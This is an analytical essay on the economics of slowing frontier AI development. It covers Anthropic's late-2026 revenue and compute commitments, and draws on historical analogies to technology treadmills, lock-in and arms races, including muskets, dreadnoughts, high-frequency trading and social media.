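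Chhabra's Senate testimony attributed China's closeness to the frontier partly to distillation, and distillation cannot be the whole explanation. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. A model distilled from several others could conceivably beat them all by combining their strengths, but the result suggests that Kimi's developer can also make progress by itself. A company that paused because it expected its imitators to stall could be badly wrong.

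### Does a model earn back its development cost?

A new model has to repay its developer before the premium disappears. Suppose it brings in a gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the model) of *G* in its first month. Suppose also that usage stays constant and that profit shrinks at the same 13-fold yearly rate as the price. The monthly rate of decline is then

λ = ln(13)/12 ≈ 0.21,

and the total profit over the model's whole life is *G*/λ, or about 4.7*G*. A model that cost more than 4.7 months of its opening profit to develop would never pay for itself. At the faster rate for new capabilities, the limit is 2.8 months. Growing usage relaxes it. If usage rose by 10% a month, the average-rate limit would be about 8.4 months.

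This test is hard to apply to a real model, because models share so much of their development. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after only seven days, too soon for GPT-6 Sol to recover its development costs by itself. But much of the work on it presumably went into its successor, so a whole company's accounts are a better guide.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's November filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute. But the expenses also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, and without those charges it would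 have made about $1.4 billion. Excluding stock compensation as well, Anthropic reported that its operating margin fell from 19% the previous quarter to 15%, though profit on that measure rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion.

These figures suggest that Anthropic's earlier models have more than paid for themselves. The company's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the models on sale in the third quarter probably cost much less to develop than those then in development. Revenue from the older models covered nearly all of the company's expenses, including work on the newer ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Few companies of its size have spent so little of their investors' money. Anthropic's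 finances could worsen if growth slows while the bills for larger data centers come due.

The filing also allows a rough estimate of how much revenue a developer protects by releasing better models. Price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue. A company that kept selling the same models and cut prices by Epoch's 47% would have lost about $5.5 billion on the same sales. Anthropic avoided most of that loss because its customers could move to better models at prices not far below the old ones. The comparison is crude because customers do not all switch suppliers as soon as a cheaper equivalent appears, so a company that kept selling the same models would at first lose less than 47% implies.

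Anthropic's third quarter also offers some evidence of what happens when a developer slips slightly. Mowshowitz writes that customers disliked several of its Opus models and that the practical quality of its models suffered for a while, just as OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, which is still fast. The summer season and customers' worries about how Anthropic retained their data may also have slowed sales. The company was still releasing models, however, and Fable 5.1 still shared first place on Artificial Analysis' index in September. The quarter therefore shows that a leading developer can have a few bad months and keep growing, but it is weak evidence of what would happen after a year without new models.

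Anthropic itself expects severe competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Companies include warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one may overstate what Anthropic's executives believe, but it is still an unusual thing to tell investors. It also describes a harder task than the one facing farmers on Cochrane's treadmill, who had to buy the next tractor, because Anthropic would have to build AI that designs its own successors.

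### Where AI developers differ from farmers

| | Farming | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Too many for any one farm to affect the price | A handful of large companies, plus a crowded field of open-weight developers |
| Product | One farm's wheat is much like another's | Models have different strengths and very different prices |
| Life of an early lead | Years, sometimes decades | Days to months |
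| Demand as prices fall | Grows little | Has grown very fast |
| Source of new technology | Mostly suppliers and public research | Mostly the developers themselves |
| Scarcest input | Land, which nobody can make | Chips, which manufacturers can make more of |
| Support for laggards | Jobs off the farm | Investors, or profits from other businesses |

The most important difference for slowing down is who develops the new technology. If farmers had agreed to stop buying new seed, seed companies and public laboratories could still have developed it, and farmers outside the agreement would have bought it. AI developers, by contrast, invent most of the technology they have to adopt. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counted only four substantial sellers of closed models. If those companies stopped advancing capabilities, much of the pressure to keep up would disappear, although the stronger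 open-weight developers could sustain some of it.

With so few sellers, each company also knows that its rivals will respond to what it does. Nobody notices when one farmer holds back, but a pause at OpenAI would make the news, and Anthropic could decide whether to match it. This makes restraint easier to coordinate than it would be among farmers. It can also make restraint harder, because a company that expects its rivals to respond immediately to every release may hurry to release first.

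Differences between products weaken the treadmill somewhat. On Artificial Analysis' October index, six different models each led at least one of the nine tests. Among the ten highest-scoring models, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 to $13.04, a spread that would not last long in a grain market. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost, but customers kept buying Claude. Some will pay much more for the last few points, because a slightly better model may finish a task that the cheaper one fails. Scarce chips also weaken the treadmill, because a cheaper rival cannot take every customer if it lacks the computing power to serve them.

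It is less clear how long such differences last. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over more repetitive work, such as routine business automation, while closed developers may hold an advantage by training on feedback from their users. That advantage would make stopping more dangerous, since a company that lost users would also lose the feedback it needs to improve its models. Epoch AI expects a fixed level of capability to be hard to defend, because open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip match frontier models within about a year. Companies must then improve their models or compete on something else, such as connections to a customer's other software. Danish farmers tried something similar with organic milk, but others learned to produce it. Software is probably harder to replace than milk once a large company has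 built it into its daily work.

### Why the industry can prosper while a holdout fails

Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while the cost of a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If demand for AI were as inelastic as demand for grain, cheaper AI would have shrunk the industry's sales. Anthropic's growth alone does not prove that the whole market grew, since it could have taken customers from rivals. But Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

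This growth may come from customers buying much more of an existing capability when it gets cheaper, as households used more light when electricity prices fell, or from customers paying for abilities that earlier models lacked. Interconnects leans toward the second explanation, arguing that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, but Anthropic's accounts fit both. If lower prices drive demand, developers could hold capabilities fixed in a general pause, keep cutting costs and still see their sales grow. If new abilities drive it, a pause would remove much of the growth that investors are counting on.

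Growing demand does not protect a company that stops releasing new models. Suppose three developers each take in $10 billion a year, and would continue to if none of them released a new model. If all three release better models, the market doubles and each takes in $20 billion. Now suppose one stops while the other two carry on, the market still doubles to $60 billion, and the price of the old model falls to 8% of its former level within a year. Even if the company that stopped sells three times as much, it takes in only $2.4 billion. Its rivals split the rest, taking in $28.8 billion each.

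The company that stopped has lost three quarters of its revenue in a booming industry, so this is still a treadmill. But on revenue alone it is not a prisoner's dilemma, because all three companies earn more when everyone releases new models than when nobody does. Farmers facing inelastic demand could agree that less new technology would have made them richer, but AI developers may have no such shared commercial interest in restraint.

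Development costs could change that. If each company had to spend more than $10 billion extra to earn its extra $10 billion, all three would end up poorer. Anthropic was close to that point in the third quarter. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the quarter before. Excluding the donation charges, its expenses rose by about $4.9 billion, which left about $0.5 billion of the new revenue. This spending may pay off later, so these figures don't prove that growth has stopped being profitable.

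### Who keeps the gains

Users probably receive the largest share of the gains. Roodman and Bye estimate that the science questions that cost 30 cents each to answer with OpenAI's o3 model in January 2025 cost 0.04 cents each with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. As in farming, competition passed the saving on to users without anyone having to negotiate for it.

Much of the revenue developers do collect goes to their suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to 60 cents of every dollar it took in. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. The money goes to cloud companies, data center builders and chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom, and not all of it is profit. But chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, so chip makers are in a strong position to raise prices.

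The tenant farmers Levins describes bid up the rent on an acre of corn until most of the profit went to the landlord. AI developers do something similar when they compete for scarce chips. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and that this was the main reason its margin shrank. A better model lets a developer earn more from each chip, so the developer and its rivals will pay more for the next one.

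Chip makers are less able than landlords to capture the gains, because they can expand supply. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of the TPU, the AI chip that Google designs, doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. If supply caught up with demand, compute prices would fall, and developers or their customers would keep more of the gains. Until then, scarcity gives a developer another reason not to pause alone, because any chips it stopped renting would go to waiting competitors, much as an early adopter takes over the land of a neighbor who has given up. The developer could avoid this by keeping the chips for safety research or for serving its existing customers, but it would have to keep paying for them.

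## How do past choices and commitments make slowing down harder?

An AI developer that has committed to renting chips for years must pay for them whether or not it trains new models, so its earlier decision makes a pause more expensive. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that present choices depend on earlier events, including small or accidental ones. In strong cases it leads to lock-in, where anyone would lose too much by leaving the current path on their own.

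### How an early lead becomes permanent

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop its typebars from jamming. By 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its teachers used QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on the layout.

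David named three conditions behind this outcome. The parts of the system had to fit together, since a keyboard is of little use without a typist who knows it. Each new user made the layout cheaper for everyone else to use. The investment was also hard to reverse, because typists could not easily retrain. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted to the typists.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built a model of the process. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them get more from a technology if more people have already chosen it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, an adopter who prefers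 A gets

10 + 0.1*a* from choosing A, and 8 + 0.1*b* from choosing B.

This adopter chooses B when 8 + 0.1*b* is greater than 10 + 0.1*a*, which happens once B leads by more than 20 users. If A has 50 users and B has 71, for example, A is worth 15 to this adopter and B is worth 15.1. People who prefer B already choose it, so from then on every later adopter chooses B and B's lead keeps growing.

Until one technology is 21 users ahead, the lead rises and falls at random, like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses. Reaching that lead takes 441 adopters on average. Both technologies start with an equal chance of taking the whole market, but if B happens to gain a lead of 10, its chance rises to about 74%. Even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the winner without knowing the order in which people arrived.

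The cost of reversing the outcome grows with the lead. When B is 21 users ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would persuade the next adopter who prefers A to choose A. When B is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 8. This is why *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in.

Neither technology is better overall in this version, so lock-in does no obvious harm, but it can in another of Arthur's examples. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each further user, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. If 100 people all choose A, their payoffs total 1,495, compared with 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

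Lock-in of this kind differs from a treadmill in how people could escape it. If all 100 adopters moved to B together, none would gain by moving back, so they would need help coordinating the move but little policing afterward. An agreement to leave a treadmill would need constant policing, because each party would gain by breaking it.

### Reactors and pesticides

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) reported that experts considered the design inferior to others and argued that it came to dominate largely because it was adopted early and heavily developed. According to Puffert's summary of the history, engineers adapted it from the power plants of nuclear submarines. During the Cold War, the political value of showing off peaceful nuclear power mattered more than finding the most efficient design.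 Engineers then gained so much experience with light water that it remained the sensible choice for each new plant, long after the political reason for hurrying had passed.

Light water's dominance was not obvious in the first years of civilian nuclear power, when gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But whether light water is inferior depends on how well the alternatives would have worked after equal investment, which nobody can observe. The case is good evidence that a rushed choice can last for decades, but weaker evidence that this one was wrong.

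Pesticides provide a more testable case. Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, asked why chemicals remain the main way to control farm pests. The alternative, integrated pest management, relies partly on insects that eat the harmful ones. One farmer can rarely adopt it alone, because pesticide drifting from neighbors' fields kills these insects. Neighboring farms have to switch together, and larger groups are harder to persuade. Farmers also learn from those nearby, which favors whichever method is already common.

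Commercial interests add to the problem. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* notes that the chemical industry promotes its products heavily, while integrated pest management is closer to a public good and attracts less sponsorship. Still, the lock-in is not always permanent. Farmers have sometimes had to reconsider when new pests invaded or existing ones became resistant to the chemicals. Lock-in can also favor integrated pest management, since an area that already uses it has reasons to continue.

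### Is harmful lock-in common?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued for decades that it is not, beginning with the keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from switching typists to the rival Dvorak layout covered the cost of retraining them within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert reports that they showed the experiments behind the strongest claims to be dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6%. He mentions a higher estimate of about 10%, but accepts that retraining would cost more than it was worth.

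Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, then divided path dependence into three degrees.

| Degree | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but causes no inefficiency | A factory keeps an old machine because a new one would cost more than it saved |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Buyers choose a video format before its rival's advantages are known |
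| Third | The outcome is bad, and people knew of a feasible way to avoid or correct it | Everyone knows that switching formats would pay, but nobody moves |

They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they expect it to be rare because anyone who sees a better path can profit from it. In Arthur's example where everyone should choose B, B's owner could win the market by subsidizing the first 20 adopters at a total cost of 63, provided A's owner did not respond. That is much less than the 390 that 100 adopters would gain. Their historical example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had a near-monopoly in the US for almost two years, but by mid-1979 the rival VHS format, which could record for longer, was outselling it by more than two to one.

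Laboratory evidence also supports them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tested how likely people were to stay with an inferior product and found no lasting lock-in. But experiments are short and easy to leave, unlike a reactor program or a twenty-year lease.

Puffert mainly replies that people often lack the foresight the objection requires. Railway builders chose track widths for local lines without knowing that the lines would later join up, and Spain still has a different gauge from most of its neighbors because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and see no market failure. Puffert accepts the label but still considers the problem important, because the costs are large and last for generations.

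Britain's small coal wagons may be a case of third-degree path dependence. Puffert cites Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the relevant railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the old wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Regulations also required the railways to carry those wagons or compensate their owners. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalized both industries. Scott did not work out what it would have cost to change the rules earlier, so the case does not quite meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

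Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, say that claims of harmful lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known." Their argument works best when the people who would gain from a change can pay for it. But if slower AI development reduced the risk of a disaster, most of the benefit would go to the public, and no company could easily collect it as profit.

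### What AI companies have promised to pay

Arthur's model is about which technology wins, and explains little about how fast it improves. It would matter for a pause if customers became so attached to one developer's models that a temporary lead could become permanent. Leads changed hands within weeks in 2026, which suggests that this has not happened yet. David's third condition, investment that is hard to reverse, applies much more directly.

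Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments when it amended its filing for a share sale in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to conditions or termination rights, so Anthropic may be able to avoid paying it. That leaves about $682 billion, with some payments running to 2045. Spread evenly over ten years, this would be $68 billion a year, as much as Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the payments were instead spread evenly to 2045, they would be about $36 billion a year, a little less than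 the company already spends on compute. The schedule therefore matters as much as the total, because if most of the payments fall due early, Anthropic has to keep growing to make them.

Contracts also differ greatly in how tightly they bind. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. Payments from December 2026 to the end of the contract would total $37.5 billion. But either company can leave on 90 days' notice, as Verdict also reported, so Anthropic could pay about $3.75 billion and leave. A twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts of data center capacity in Kentucky is at the other extreme, and it will outlast several generations of chips.

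Lenders may have fixed claims too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The deal had not been confirmed as closed at the time. Deals like this spread the risk of a slowdown to people who have never invested in an AI developer.

The companies that own much of the infrastructure have made even larger commitments. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out." The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Adding Anthropic's commitments would count some infrastructure twice, because Anthropic's payments to Google and Amazon help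 cover those companies' data center spending.

These ties could make the contracts easier to renegotiate. PitchBook describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest shareholders and largest commercial partners. A supplier with no stake in Anthropic might insist on full payment, but Google would damage its own investment if it pushed Anthropic into bankruptcy. Google would still have to pay its own construction bills, so it might be more willing to delay Anthropic's payments than to cancel them.

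### How fixed payments change the cost of a delay

A developer that rented chips by the day could save money by stopping training, but one with a long contract would have to keep paying. The contract removes that saving, but it does not by itself make stopping less profitable than continuing, because the developer owes the money either way.

Suppose a developer stops training for three months and therefore loses $3 billion in profit from sales, before counting training costs. The compute it would have used for training costs $2 billion. The table shows how the net cost of the pause depends on the contract and on what the developer does with the chips.

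| Contract and use of the chips | Saved or earned | Net cost of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can cancel the compute | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| It must pay and leaves the chips idle | Nothing | $3 billion |
| It must pay and uses them for safety research | No immediate revenue | $3 billion, but with research to show for it |
| It must pay and earns $1.5 billion by serving customers | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
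| It must pay and rents them out for $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The last row is possible when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, because compute bought at short notice then costs extra. A developer with an old, cheap contract could therefore rent out its spare chips at a profit, if the contract allowed it. But the chips might go to a rival that was still training.

Developers already share computing facilities in this way. Techopedia quotes Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, saying that the company was about to run more of Claude's inference, the work of answering users, on Colossus, a giant cluster operated by the rival developer xAI. A cluster built by one developer can therefore serve another's customers, though this example doesn't show that all training hardware would be equally good at serving users.

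If every frontier developer stopped training at once, a large amount of compute would become available, and the rental price of their chips would probably fall. The developers might then move from the last row of the table toward the second. But each would lose fewer sales than if it paused alone, because no rival would be releasing a better model. Whether a joint pause would cost each company more or less than pausing alone depends on which effect is larger.

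### Does the money require better models?

A developer must pay rent on its data center leases and interest on its loans, but it can cover both with revenue from models it has already trained. A large commitment to compute therefore does not commit it to a particular pace of progress. Pacing would leave companies free to sell the models they have, so a developer with enough customers could shift its training chips to serving them, use some of the income to fund safety research, and still pay its suppliers.

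Revenue from an old model does not last if rivals keep improving theirs and prices keep falling. Commitments that require only revenue therefore create pressure to build better models, slowly at first and then faster. Anthropic's cash would help it through a short pause. The $131 billion it still held in October would cover more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending, though that rate is rising quickly.

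A joint slowdown would only partly relieve this pressure. Without better models to compete with, existing ones would keep their customers longer. But developers would still find cheaper ways to run them, and competition would force them to pass some of the savings on to users. Developers could then pay their fixed bills only if usage grew fast enough to make up for the lower prices.

Unlike landlords, investors have bought a share of future profits. If they paid a price based on expectations of rapid progress, steady revenue will disappoint them even if the company pays every bill. The company's shares would then fall, making it more expensive to raise money and reducing the value of employees' stock.

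Anthropic's shareholders would have limited power to force it to speed up. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. A company organized by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Directors who accepted lower profits for the sake of safety would therefore have some legal and practical protection. But investors and lenders could still refuse to fund the company, so these rules protect a developer best when it does not need new funding.

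The wider stock market also puts pressure on governments, because about 40% of it is tied to AI. Axios adds that a record one-third of US wealth depends on those shares. If a mandatory slowdown cut the value of AI-related shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10%, even if other shares held their value. Many voters would notice the loss in their retirement savings long before they could see any benefit from averting a disaster. A slowdown that investors expected, or one that left current products on sale, would probably do less damage than a sudden halt.

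Whether the AI companies could have avoided this position depends on what they knew when they signed their contracts. Long contracts made before the safety incidents of summer 2026 may be second-degree path dependence, in which new information makes a reasonable decision regrettable. Contracts signed after a company had called for a slowdown are closer to the third degree, because the company already knew that it might want to stop. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX shows that at least some suppliers will accept a short notice period. Such flexibility usually costs more, so a developer that expects to pause would have to decide whether it is worth the price.

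## When have competitors been unable to stop adopting a technology?

Long contracts can commit a company to continuing even after its rivals stop. But people adopted muskets, battleships, faster trading computers and social media largely because their rivals had, and attempts to stop the competition had little effect.

### Muskets in New Zealand

The muskets Europeans brought to New Zealand did not decide battles at first. Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* recounts that around 1807, warriors of the Ngāti Whātua tribe, armed only with traditional weapons, ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi force that had muskets. But Ngāpuhi went on to acquire more guns than anyone else and raided as far as Cook Strait, at the southern end of the North Island. According to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, Ngāpuhi made captives from their raids produce goods, which they traded for more muskets for further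 raids.

DigitalNZ's *The Musket Wars 1818* says tribes without muskets were defenseless in the early years and very likely to be wiped out or enslaved. According to NZHistory, a government history site, the wars, which lasted from 1818 to the early 1830s, may have killed more people than the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War. The population was perhaps 100,000, so 18,000 deaths would have been nearly one person in five.

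Watters's *Musket wars* lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and flight among the ways that tribes tried to avoid fighting. These could prevent a particular attack, but the other side still had its guns. No government ruled all the tribes, so nobody could enforce a limit on the gun trade. A tribe that gave up its own supply would have had to trust neighbors who had strong reasons to keep theirs.

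The arms race continued until almost every tribe had muskets, and uneasy truces followed around 1830. NZHistory's *End of the wars* also attributes the truces to exhaustion, since tribal economies could no longer support fighting on such a scale. Ngāpuhi's early lead had reinforced itself, but it did not last because other tribes could buy the same guns.

### Battleships in Britain and Germany

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made older ones obsolete. Britain had more older battleships than anyone else, so Germany could hope to catch up. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German building program, recalled in *England and the German Fleet* (1920) that the British had at first assumed Germany could not afford a first-class fleet. If he was right, Britain saw little reason to bargain in the years when the program would have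 been easiest to limit.

Britain was an island that depended on sea trade, so falling behind Germany in the naval race could have meant losing a war. Germany had less to gain from continuing. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, the race was decided almost as soon as it started. Britain entered the First World War with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, while Germany had 26.

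The most serious attempt to stop the naval race came in February 1912, when Richard Haldane, Britain's war minister, went secretly to Berlin. According to *World War I Centennial Haldane Mission* (Sass), he brought a proposal to limit the number of ships each side could build. *Doomed to failure* (Röhl 2014) explains that a German shipping director and a British financier had brought the two governments together, but that Kaiser Wilhelm II took Britain's readiness to talk as confirmation that London had changed its position. If he thought his fleet had caused the change, the offer gave him a reason to keep building. Germany also wanted a promise of British neutrality, and its chancellor rejected the British cabinet's best offer.

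In March 1912 Germany expanded its naval program again. Mental Floss reports that Tirpitz wanted to build three dreadnoughts a year instead of two, and that the chancellor and the ambassador in London warned this would push Germany toward war but won only a compromise. Even at three ships a year, Germany would have needed more than six years to close the 1914 gap with Britain if Britain had built none.

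Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, publicly invited Germany three times before 1914 to take a "holiday" from building battleships, according to the International Churchill Society. Germany's rulers opposed the idea, and so did the British opposition, much of the press and some of Churchill's own colleagues. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that probably only Churchill took it seriously, though the German ambassador reported home that Churchill meant it. A holiday would have frozen the fleets at their existing sizes, which suited Britain because it was ahead.

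Neither Britain nor Germany would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage, and Tirpitz could in effect veto any agreement. The pressure to continue thus came at least partly from inside the German government, which weakens the naval race as an example of a treadmill. If Germany had stopped alone, it would have remained behind Britain, as it did anyway, and would have saved the money. Naval powers did agree to limit battleships in 1922, after the First World War had removed Germany from the contest.

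### Faster computers in financial markets

On an electronic exchange, trading firms post prices at which they will buy or sell. Suppose a firm offers shares at £10.00, and public news makes them worth £10.01. The firm sends a message to withdraw its offer while other firms send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains a penny a share at the seller's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives.

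*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why the profit persists even when every firm has fast equipment. If all the firms see the news at the same instant and own identical machines, the exchange still processes one message first, and its sender takes all the profit. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to win these opportunities, but didn't make them smaller or rarer. Within about a decade, the race went from thousandths of a second to millionths and sometimes billionths, as firms paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

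The cost was hard to measure because ordinary market records omit messages from traders who lose a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. They found 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the races made up about 22% of trading volume.

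An average race was worth only about £2, but at that rate races in the shares of the 100 largest companies alone would have been worth more than £100,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add about half a basis point to the cost of other trading, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. They estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, but that figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London results.

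Six firms won 82% of the races. A slow firm that posts prices loses every race to withdraw them, but it can protect itself by leaving a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. In the researchers' model, the gap that fast firms set is just wide enough for slow firms to break even. A trading firm that stays slow can therefore miss out on the race profits and still remain in business, while investors pay for the wider gap.

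Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A speed advantage of 10 millionths of a second would then matter only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, or about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, rival buyers would have to outbid each other in the same auction, so most of the gain would go to the seller.

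Several exchanges proposed a smaller change, a "speed bump" that briefly delays some orders so that firms have time to withdraw old prices. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals from 2015 to 2019, but found no broad agreement among regulators on what to do. A lobbyist for the fast traders called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, and until recently there was little data to refute him. Exchanges earn revenue from the race by selling fast data feeds and space beside their own computers. The race costs each investor so little that few would campaign against it.

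### Social media among students

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether people use social media that they would rather nobody used. In the summer of 2023, they recruited more than 1,000 US college students and asked how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To discourage bluffing, they told the students that a computer would generate an offer and anyone who had asked for more would get nothing.

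Each user answered for three situations. In the second and third, they considered a larger study that would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at their university signed up.

| What happens on campus | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| This student leaves after the others have been offered money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
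| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These answers give a rough dollar estimate of what the average user loses by quitting alone, which is $55 for TikTok. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it and $79 worse off as the only one without it. For Instagram, the figures are $6 and $53. On average, users would rather use the app than be the only one without it, but they would most prefer a campus without the app. Individual users differ, with 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users putting a negative value on their app's existence, while many of the others benefit from it.

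The second row of the table suggests that a collective exit would be hard to sustain. About 70% of student users still valued having the app when they expected many others to leave, so many of them would be tempted to return. In Arthur's model of lock-in, people who switch together have no reason to go back, but some of these students would have one. The result is not conclusive, because the other students had only been asked to leave and some would have stayed.

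The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, where one person's use does little to exclude anyone else, and found that students wanted those apps to exist. The questions themselves are therefore less likely to have produced the negative values. A bigger problem is that many users refused to take part. Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would join the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who joined. Students may also want a break from TikTok more than they want it to disappear, since only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it when asked directly, while 60% would give up money for a month's break on campus.

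Users who wished the app did not exist most often stayed on it because they feared missing out. Platforms can profit from that fear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, note that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, which makes staying off the app worse without improving the product. They suggest restricting such features, limiting notifications by default and perhaps taxing use.

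Most existing restrictions protect children. By early 2026, 34 US states and the District of Columbia restricted phones in schools, and Australia had banned social media accounts for children under 16. For adults, some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to spend time offline together. A student who quits an app alone still lives among people who use it. The founders concede that nobody knows whether such schemes will become popular.

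### Do people ever refuse a useful technology?

Failures like these encourage people to believe that nobody can stop a useful technology. The AI startup Mechanize says that "full automation is inevitable," but the Cosmos Institute disputes this in a point-by-point rebuttal.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects counterexamples in which technologies were abandoned or delayed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust," a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Some delays resulted from mistakes, as when English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

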